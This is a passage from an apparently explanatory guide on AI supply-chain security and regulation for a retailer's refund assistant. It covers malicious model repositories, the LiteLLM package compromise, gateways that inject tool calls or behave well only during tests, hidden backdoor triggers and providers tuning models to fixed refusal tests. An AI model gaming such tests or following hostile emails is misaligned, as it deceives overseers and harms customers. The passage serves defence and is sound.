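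Staying with one provider costs the least and exposes customers' data to the fewest companies. The retailer has one contract to review, and one prompt may work for both the main model and the fallback. A fallback from the same provider would have been enough in June, since Opus 4.8 stayed available, but it gives no protection if the provider bans the retailer or has a complete outage.

A second provider covers those cases, but the retailer must then accept another set of data terms, protect another set of keys and learn another model's weaknesses. The added risk depends on how the retailer uses the second model. Suppose a hostile email works 1% of the time on the main model and 5% on the second, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 20 emails has an 18% chance of at least one success if the retailer uses only the main model, and a 46% chance if it splits traffic evenly between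 the two. Keeping the second model on standby and sending it only test emails is safer, but gives the retailer less experience of using it with real customers.

If the retailer runs an open-weight model itself, no provider can retire or alter its copy. The retailer must also run the servers, update the software and supply any safety classifiers. Attackers who download the same weights can practise on them indefinitely without a provider noticing. The hardware is expensive for a small user. At two cents an email, the retailer's hosted model costs about $14,600 a year. Two rented graphics servers, so that one can fail, would cost about $70,000 at an assumed $4 an hour each, before salaries. On these figures, self-hosting would become cheaper above around 9,600 emails a day, if the two servers could handle that many. A cheaper compromise is to rent an open-weight model that several hosts offer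 and test it on two of them, since hosts may run the same weights differently.

### Do several providers remove the risk?

Using several providers reduces risk much less than it seems to if the same event can stop them all. Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, that rises to about 4.6 hours, about 20 times as long.

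Companies can easily overlook events that would cut off several models or services at once. A company that buys Claude and Gemini through Google Cloud has two providers but one host, and probably one account that a billing dispute or a stolen password could shut down. Buying the same model through several clouds doesn't protect a company if the model itself is withdrawn. In June, customers lost Fable 5 on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran.

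Providers and hosts also depend on a small number of chip makers. A chip shortage leaves them with less spare capacity, although servers already running keep working. If a large provider fails, its customers will turn to the others at about the same time, and some will find their fallback full. Customers can reduce this risk by paying to reserve capacity in advance.

For a company outside the US, a second American provider is also poor protection against an American export ban, because both providers are subject to the same government. One would have worked in June, when the order covered only two Anthropic models. But Just Security raises the possibility that other models with similar weaknesses could face similar restrictions, and Anthropic argued in its defence that GPT-5.5 could do the same things. MarketScale reports that European officials worried during the suspension about their dependence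 on decisions in Washington.

| Event | Second model, same provider | Second US provider | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against one or two models | Works | Works | Works |
| Provider-wide outage | Fails | Works, unless they share a host or run out of capacity | Works |
| Provider bans the customer | Fails | Works | Works |
| The customer's client bans the provider | Fails | Works | Works, unless the client also bans the model's maker |
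| US export ban on all its most capable models | Works only if the ban spares it | Works only if the ban spares it | Keeps running, though using it may become illegal |

A web form and trained staff would get the retailer through every event in the table. This fallback is slow, and it stays useful only if some employees still decide refund claims regularly. The retailer could send staff a few dozen claims a day even when the assistant is working well, to keep them in practice and give the security team human decisions to compare with the model's.

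## How can an attack reach a company through its AI suppliers?

A second provider or host protects the retailer if one model becomes unavailable, but it also gives attackers another company to break into. Attackers who breach a supplier that holds the retailer's data or keys don't need to fool the refund assistant. The table covers the supply chain from training data to the suppliers' own contractors.

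| Link | What an attacker can gain | What the retailer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Influence over what a model learns | The source of each dataset it uses itself; for a hosted model, only what the provider publishes |
| Model files | Control of the machine that loads the file, or a hidden behaviour in the model | The publisher's account, the file format and any signature |
| Software libraries | Keys and passwords on every machine that installs them | Exact versions, hashes and the age of each release |
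| Hosts | Stored prompts and files, or control of the model that customers call | What the host stores, where and for how long |
| Gateways and resellers | All traffic in readable form, and the power to change it | Who runs the gateway, and whether its answers match the official service's |
| Connected tools | Whatever the tool may read or change | Each tool's permissions and activity logs |
| Contractors | Customers' contact details, or access to training data | The provider's list of subcontractors and what each one receives |

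### Model files that carry malware

Developers often download open-weight models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Some file formats can store program code alongside the weights, and that code runs when someone loads the model. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies recommend formats that hold only weights, which they say rarely have significant drawbacks.

A safe format doesn't protect against the other files in the download. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The repository's owner had copied the description of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter model almost word for word. The malware came from a separate script, `loader.py`, which fetched a program that steals information from Windows computers. The repository showed 244,000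 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, but HiddenLayer thought the figure was almost certainly inflated. The download count is therefore weak evidence of how many people ran the script, and popularity is a poor reason to trust a model.

The retailer's developers could avoid this trap by following the link from OpenAI's own website and first trying any new model on an isolated machine that holds no keys. The agencies also recommend a model registry, which is a list of verified, tested and approved versions. The retailer could then set its servers to load only those versions.

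Attackers can also target the model-hosting site itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July that began with a malicious dataset and exposed several internal credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said its own models had caused the breach. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own servers. A security team that plans to investigate incidents with a hosted model should test beforehand whether the provider's safeguards block real attack logs.

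### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway, a server that handles all their model traffic. If the retailer added a second provider, its developers might well install LiteLLM.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Attackers could have used those secrets to get into the retailer's order database and its accounts with both AI providers.

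The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identifies three weaknesses. The build system didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran a compromised copy. Every step of the build shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

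The malware was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug made it keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. One victim, FutureSearch, noticed this and gives its account in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first warning 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the block on downloads at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM gives a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes, but it tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. A security team should search the full period from 10:39 to 16:00.

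Users and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image were unaffected because the image fixes the version of every package it uses. Other companies can get the same protection from a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each package, including packages that other packages depend on.

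PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release newer than a chosen age, such as three days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped both this attack and a related one on the telnyx package, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours 42 minutes. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so the retailer needs a way to let those through. It works only if someone else finds the malware within three days, which might not have happened here if the attackers had written better code.

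The attack began with a security scanner, and one known victim was Mercor, the company that measured Fable 5's performance before and after its classifier changed. Mercor also recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. An attacker in that position might also try to alter training examples, which a company that rents the finished model could not check.

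### Gateways that read, change or replace answers

A gateway operator can read everything that passes through the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which then opens another connection to the provider. Between the two connections, even an honest gateway handles the prompt, the answer and every tool call in plain text. A dishonest operator, or an attacker who has broken into the gateway, could copy customers' emails or change which order the assistant refunds. If the agent writes software, a changed tool call could run commands with all the developer's permissions.

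*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Liu et al., 2026) examined 428 commodity gateways. Nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them, or about 2% and 4% of the sample. Two gateways changed their behaviour to evade detection, so some others may have passed the tests by behaving well during them. These rates apply to commodity gateways, not to large cloud hosts such as Amazon Bedrock.

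Audits by Fang and colleagues suggest that some resellers may also sell one model and serve another. If the retailer's reseller did this, the release gate might have tested the real model while customers got a weaker one. Fang and colleagues warn that a reseller can recognise a fixed set of test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The retailer should therefore use test questions that look like ordinary traffic and replace them regularly.

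*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the gateway inside protected hardware that lets customers verify which program it is running. Until that is common, buying directly from the provider or from an established host is the simpler defence. The retailer's hosted model costs about $14,600 a year, so a reseller offering 30% off would save it less than $4,400 a year, too little to justify letting an unknown company read every customer's email.

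If the company ran its own gateway, it would keep outsiders away from the traffic but put the keys for every provider on one server. A spending limit on each key would reduce the losses if the keys were stolen. The $100 refund limit still works against a tampered tool call, as long as the code enforcing it runs after the gateway returns the answer.

### Stolen tokens from connected AI tools

Companies often connect AI products to their email or customer records with OAuth tokens, which let one online service act inside another on a user's behalf. A thief who has the token usually doesn't need the user's password or second login step.

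In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites made by Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores their sales and support records. Salesloft traced the attack to its GitHub account, which the intruders had access to between March and June, according to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

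The attackers stole data from Salesforce from at least 8 to 18 August, according to Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and cloud keys that would open further systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

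Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, at least 12 days after the thefts began. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), didn't mention any stolen tokens. The notice therefore gave customers no reason to change the passwords stored in their support records. Google published its warning on 26 August. Two days later it reported that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

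Tighter limits on the tokens would have reduced the losses. Suppose the retailer has two million customer records and its assistant looks up about 6,000 a day. If the order system limited the assistant's token to 10,000 lookups a day and blocked bulk exports, a thief would need 200 days to copy everything. In ten days the thief would get 100,000 records, or 5% of the total, which is still a serious breach. If an alert went off when the daily count passed 8,000, the retailer could stop the theft much sooner.

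Employees can also connect AI tools that their company never bought. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel (2026) traced an intrusion to Context.ai, an AI tool used by one of its employees. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions, according to a statement by Context in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Attackers broke into Context in March and probably took users' tokens. They took over the employee's Google account, reached Vercel's internal systems and read settings that some customers had stored there. Vercel told those customers to replace any keys in the settings they hadn't marked as sensitive, because its systems could decrypt them.

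Context had found the March intrusion and hired investigators. According to its *Security Update*, it learned only later, partly from Vercel, that the attackers had probably taken tokens as well. So the retailer should revoke a supplier's tokens as soon as the supplier reports any intrusion, without waiting for proof of theft. Requiring an administrator's approval before staff connect an outside app to a work account could also have prevented the Vercel attack at the start.

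### A breach at a provider's vendor

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its API website. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had exported some of its data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day, 17 days after the discovery. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers among the data that may have leaked. The attacker got no prompts, passwords or API keys.

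Those details could still help a criminal write a convincing message to the person who manages the retailer's OpenAI account. OpenAI reminded customers that it never asks for passwords or API keys by email, text or chat. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began wider reviews of its vendors. The leak would have been smaller if OpenAI had sent Mixpanel a random number for each user instead of a name and email address, which aren't needed to count page visits.

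The retailer could not have prevented this breach, but it can share less data with its suppliers. It could register for the API with a shared email address that doesn't reveal an administrator's name. Before an email goes to the model, the retailer's software could replace card numbers, phone numbers and street addresses with placeholders, then restore them in the reply if necessary. The software will miss some personal details because customers write freely. And if the assistant needs the street address to investigate a missing parcel, the retailer has to send it.

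### How many AI suppliers are vulnerable?

There is no good estimate of how common this risk is. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports Black Kite's finding that 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200, had unfixed critical flaws. Black Kite sells tools for monitoring suppliers' security, so it benefits from an alarming number. Some of these flaws may also be on machines that hold no customer data. HiddenLayer likewise sells protection for AI models, although its report concerned a specific repository that Hugging Face then removed.

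Counts of victims have similar problems. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also reports that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. Exposure to the malicious package doesn't mean that attackers used what they took. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, but a victim has an interest in making an attack look widespread.

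The retailer will learn more by asking each supplier how quickly it fixes critical flaws, which data it keeps and when it last replaced its keys.

### What a signature or a list of components can prove

To sign a model file, its publisher computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key published the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model behaves well. If a contractor had poisoned the training data, the publisher would unknowingly sign the poisoned model. NCSC-NZ and its partners also warn that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

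Even proof of origin can fail if an attacker has stolen the publisher's credentials. The malicious LiteLLM releases reached PyPI through the project's real account, so their hashes would have matched the ones PyPI listed. A separate signature would have helped only if the attackers couldn't reach the signing key and customers had checked for the signature. LiteLLM now signs its gateway images and uses PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones and lets users see when a release didn't come through the usual process.

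An AI bill of materials lists the models and datasets in a system, with their sources and known limits. A software bill of materials does the same for libraries. On the afternoon of 24 March, a company with current lists could have found, within minutes, every system that contained LiteLLM. Other companies had to search their servers and might have missed copies that another package had installed.

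A list can't show whether a component is safe, and it is only useful if it matches what is running. The retailer releases a new fraud model every week, so its software should produce a new list with each release. The list wouldn't include Mixpanel or Context.ai, because neither is a component of the assistant. The retailer needs a second list that covers its suppliers, their subcontractors and the apps its staff have connected.

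### What tests for hidden backdoors can find

Model scanners mainly check files for malicious code. They can catch known malware, but the eight-country guidance cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the checks on popular sharing sites. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it doesn't have to contain any code.

Behaviour tests can reveal poisoning that makes a model worse or more biased on ordinary inputs. They find a backdoor only if a test happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases. At two cents a test, trying them all would cost $20 billion.

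The agencies suggest several indirect methods:

- A company can train several models on different data and compare their answers. The retailer could do this with its fraud model and investigate claims on which two versions disagree, but only a claim containing the trigger would expose a backdoor.
- Pruning or further fine-tuning may damage a hidden behaviour, often at some cost to the model's performance. Without knowing the trigger, the retailer couldn't tell whether it had worked.
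- Monitoring may catch strange outputs once someone uses the backdoor, which could be after the first loss.

More specialized tools for these tasks are appearing, but the agencies warn that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. A clean result therefore shows only that one tool found nothing. The limits the retailer enforces in code work whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### The eight-country guidance

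The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* is intended for organisations that develop or deploy AI systems or components. It was produced by agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guidance treats AI mostly as an addition to ordinary supply-chain security. For example, AI hardware needs the same signed drivers, verified start-up and separate management networks as other equipment.

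The main advice added in the March 2026 revision is that companies should keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, test models' performance at the start and periodically, and revise their risk management when they adopt AI. The agencies also tell companies to identify suppliers' subcontractors, require prompt reports of incidents and prepare a response plan for the AI supply chain. A retailer can ask a large provider for all this, but as a small customer it may have to accept what the provider already publishes.

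The guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that the retailer should start by limiting what its access tokens can reach and locking its library versions. Both take little effort and would have limited the Drift and LiteLLM attacks. Searching for backdoors can come later, though the lack of a famous case is only weak evidence of safety, because a good backdoor would be hard to notice. If the retailer has only an afternoon to spare, it could list every outside app that can read its customers' records and disconnect the ones nobody uses.

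## What do laws, standards and contracts require when a model changes?

A small customer usually has to accept its provider's published terms, unless a law gives it more protection. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on changes to AI systems. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if anyone uses their AI's output there, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

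The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. Refund handling and fraud detection aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties don't apply to the retailer's assistant or fraud model. If the retailer also bought a system from a vendor to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk.

The Act uses the word "provider" more broadly than AI companies do. A company is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The retailer is therefore the legal provider of its refund assistant, even though it rents the language model. "System provider" is a clearer name for this role. For the hiring system, the vendor is the system provider and the retailer is the deployer.

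### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's rules for most high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Start date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; a duty to support staff in learning about AI |
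| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude |
| 2 August 2026 | A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on sale before August; a ban on AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent |
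| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for systems used in hiring, education, credit and similar areas |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

So the vendor of the hiring system doesn't yet have to reassess it after a change. But the refund assistant must already tell customers they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A developer who rewrites the prompt to sound friendlier could delete the disclosure line and put the retailer in breach. The retailer should add a test for the disclosure to the release gate.

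Providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, and keep it up to date. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duty to update documentation doesn't require providers to notify the retailer before a change or to keep a version unchanged.

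### When a change is a "substantial modification"

Before selling a high-risk system, the system provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, explains when a later change is a substantial modification. The change must be one that the system provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and it must either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

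Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment, even if the current deployer keeps using it. For hiring systems, the provider does this assessment without an outside body. EU guidance on product rules lets the provider skip tests of anything the change didn't affect.

CERRE's main example is also a retailer with a hiring system, which the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

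| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, and adds attendance data and video analysis | Probably |
| The retailer uses it for all job openings | Unclear, since the purpose grows but stays within hiring |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Depends on whether the assessment planned for this and whether results shift between groups of applicants |
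| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear, since the risks may change although the code and training data don't |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends largely on whether the assessment anticipated it |

The vendor can therefore save itself work by planning changes in advance. It might state in the first assessment that it will retrain the system every month on the same kind of data, that accuracy will fall by no more than two points for any group, and that each version must resist hidden instructions in a set of test CVs. Updates within those limits would probably not need a new assessment. A plan that allowed any future language model would be much less convincing, because the vendor can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet.

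In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which updates count as substantial. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series. Companies like them would benefit from a narrow rule, though the periodic check would partly offset that benefit.

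CERRE also points to draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. A security team may find the guidance's criteria easier to apply. They are whether a software update opens a new route of attack, makes a new kind of attack possible or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Letting the refund assistant change delivery addresses would clearly meet these criteria. A new snapshot might too, but the retailer would have to test it to find out.

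The AI Act's rule works less well when systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risks of surgery. A second system uses the estimates to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses them to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems then receive estimates unlike the ones their vendors tested them with, and the alarms may become less reliable even though none of the three systems has undergone a substantial modification.

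It can also be unclear how the Act applies to staged releases. If the hiring vendor tries a new version on 5% of applicants, an authority could see this as research or as the release of a modified system. The Act exempts research before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Testing a high-risk system in those conditions requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

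The high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This gives a vendor a reason not to change an old hiring system, even to fix security flaws. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a security fix could count as a significant change.

### When a deployer takes on the system provider's duties

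The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can become a system's provider. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third way doesn't require any technical change. The retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system if it wrote a prompt that made a general chat system rank CVs. CERRE finds the case less clear if staff rank applicants by hand and use a chat system only to summarise CVs.

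The original system provider must then help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limits and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The rule has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, but CERRE considers it unclear whether they still owe help. The Omnibus added both duties to those that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

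A deployer that doesn't take on this role has lighter duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retailer will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the hiring system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the retailer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system, so its staff need to be able to rank applicants without it. CERRE finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the contract should require this.

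Different rules apply to a company that alters a general-purpose model. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

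The retailer's fine-tuning would fall far below that threshold. Suppose the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the retailer fine-tunes it once on 5,000 replies of 500 tokens each. That is 2.5 million tokens, while a third of the original training would be 5 trillion, or two million times as many. But Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on this scale can badly weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is harmless. The threshold determines who has to write documentation, and a security team can't use it to decide which changes to test.

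### Stricter rules for banks

Financial companies in the EU already have much stricter rules on technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and others since 17 January 2025. It covers digital services they buy on an ongoing basis, a definition broad enough to include a hosted language model.

Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to decide which suspicious payments to block. DORA requires the bank to list the contract in a register of all its technology suppliers, which its supervisor can inspect. Because blocking payments is probably a critical or important function, the contract must also meet stricter conditions:

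- The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service.
- The bank and its supervisor may inspect and audit the supplier.
- The supplier must keep the service running for an adequate transition period while the bank moves to another supplier or takes the work in-house.

The bank must have a documented exit plan and test it. It must also be able to end the contract if its monitoring reveals changes that could alter how the service performs. A retailer could include most of these requirements in its own plans, though it has no supervisor requiring it to.

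DORA applies to most model providers only through their contracts with customers. If a provider refuses the required audit clause, a bank can't lawfully use its service for a critical function. EU supervisors directly oversee only the suppliers they have designated as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. So when a bank uses Claude through Amazon, supervisors directly oversee Amazon's cloud business but not Anthropic.

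DORA also wasn't written for models that change. An audit could show when a provider changed its classifier and who approved it, but the bank would still have to run its own tests to find out whether the model had become easier to manipulate. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would have no hosted-model contract to register, but it would have to manage the model's risks like those of its other systems.

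### NIST's drafts

In the United States, NIST's AI security guidance is mostly voluntary for private companies and partly unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The general framework is final, but the profile is an initial preliminary draft from 16 December 2025. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, and the document's history lists no later version.

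The draft covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The part on components matters most for a company whose models keep changing. A contract that refers to the profile should name the draft by date, since its provisions could change in a later version.

NIST has also been developing control overlays for AI, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. Its 2025 proposal included overlays for generative AI assistants, for companies that fine-tune predictive models, for agents and for AI developers. These would cover both the retailer's assistant and its fraud model. When the draft profile came out, NIST was still working on the overlays and planned to give an update at a workshop in January.

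The catalogue itself is final, and companies can use it now. Under it, organisations should analyse the security impact of a change before making it, control changes to a system's configuration and agree with suppliers on how they will report a compromise. These controls suit the retailer's own prompts and weekly training. They help less with hosted models, because a company can analyse a provider's change in advance only if it knows about the change. The eight-country guidance on suppliers is also final, but equally voluntary.

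### Three triggers for disclosure

Words such as "substantial" and "material" leave providers a lot of freedom to decide which changes to disclose. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing them with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full | A snapshot that stops refusing many harmful requests |
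| Drift | Answers to a large set of test prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation | GPT-4's change of answer format in 2023 |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, classifier, routing, tools or computing budget | Log and disclose it within a fixed period | Fable 5's stricter classifier |

The proposal is not law, and Abraham and Bucknall do not specify exact limits. A low limit would overwhelm customers with notices, while a high one would miss changes that matter to a few of them. They note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and retesting.

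One objection is that providers would tune their models to the tests. Suppose a regulator measured refusals with 500 fixed prompts. A provider whose new model refused too few of them could train it on those prompts until the score returned to normal, and the model might still comply with other harmful requests. This needn't be deliberate, since engineers who see the score every week will tend to fix whatever lowers it.

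Abraham and Bucknall accept the objection. They suggest replacing the test prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Secret prompts could also help expose tuning to the public ones. If refusals fell by 1 point on the public prompts and by 12 points on comparable secret prompts, the public score would no longer be credible.

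The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on whether the provider changed a component, such as the classifier, rather than on a score. But outsiders can't see most components, so the trigger relies on honest records and on someone with the power to inspect them. A well-chosen drift test would be more useful for faults the provider hasn't noticed, such as Anthropic's in August 2025.

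### What to ask for in a contract

A deployer can ask for some of the same protection in its contract. The last column shows what large providers publicly offer or have done.

| Term | What to ask for | What large providers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The date and component of each change to weights, classifiers, hidden prompts or routing | Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default version; other notices mostly cover new models |
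| Retirement | Six months, with no shutdown in the busy season | OpenAI: six months for general models, three for specialised ones; Anthropic: 60 days |
| Pinned versions | Fixed weights, and notice when anything around them changes | Anthropic fixes the weights but can change the classifiers and router |
| Incident reports | A report within 72 hours of any intrusion or serious fault | OpenAI announced the Mixpanel breach a day after receiving the affected data; Anthropic explained its 2025 faults after weeks of investigation |
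| Right to test | Written permission for repeated security tests | Six of nine providers restrict benchmarking or have terms that may discourage it |
| Data limits | A maximum storage time, fixed locations and no training on customers' emails | Terms vary by model; Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable 5 |
| Help with exit | Export of prompts, logs and training data, and time to run both models | The old model usually runs until its retirement date; OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the original |

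EU data-protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data without undue delay. A model becoming easier to manipulate isn't a data breach, so the contract needs to cover faults in safeguards separately.

A customer that commits to spending a large amount each year could also ask for the right to leave if a new version of the model fails the customer's own release tests. The provider would have trouble tuning the model to tests it hasn't seen. Because a customer could invent a harsh test to escape the contract, the provider would probably want some protection, such as a neutral expert to confirm the failure.

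The retailer has almost no power to negotiate any of this with OpenAI or Anthropic, because it spends only about $14,600 a year on its hosted model. A large bank can get more, because it spends more and because DORA forbids it to sign without certain terms. Large cloud hosts can also bargain with model providers, and their customers may benefit. From December 2027, the AI Act should also help small companies that build high-risk systems, because their model suppliers will have to agree in writing to give them the necessary assistance. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish voluntary template terms for contracts with some suppliers, which would spare small companies from drafting their own.

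The retailer has more influence over the vendor of its hiring system, which may be a small company that needs the business. But the vendor can't safely promise more than its own suppliers promise it. If its model provider can retire a model with 60 days' notice, the vendor may be unable to keep a promise to use the same model for six months. The retailer should ask which model the system uses, how much notice the provider must give before retiring it, and what the vendor plans to do then.

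Even a good contract may cover only a small part of the damage. Software contracts commonly limit a supplier's liability to the past year's fees. Under such a limit, the retailer could recover at most $14,600, and thieves taking $4,000 a day would exceed that on the fourth day. A notice clause also would not have prevented the government-ordered suspension of Fable 5.

A small customer gains more from comparing providers' published terms than from trying to negotiate them. If the retailer needs three months to test a replacement, OpenAI's six months' notice for general models is enough, but Anthropic's 60 days isn't. The retailer should save a dated copy of the terms it relied on and check for new versions, because providers can change their terms too.

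## How should security teams work with developers from the design stage onward?

Before anyone has written code, the retailer can easily choose a provider that gives enough notice to test a replacement model. A year later, its prompts, tests and connections all fit the provider it chose, so switching means rebuilding much of the assistant. Security staff who first see a project in the week before launch can still find flaws, but developers have already made most of the choices that determine how much damage a flaw can do.

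### Decisions that are hard to take back

Suppose the retailer were redesigning its refund assistant from scratch. Many choices would stay easy to change. For example, a developer can reword the prompt or lower the refund limit in minutes. This table lists choices that would become harder to change.

| Decision | At the design stage | A year after launch |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant may do | Grant only the tools and records it needs | Staff and other software rely on the wider access, so each cut may break something |
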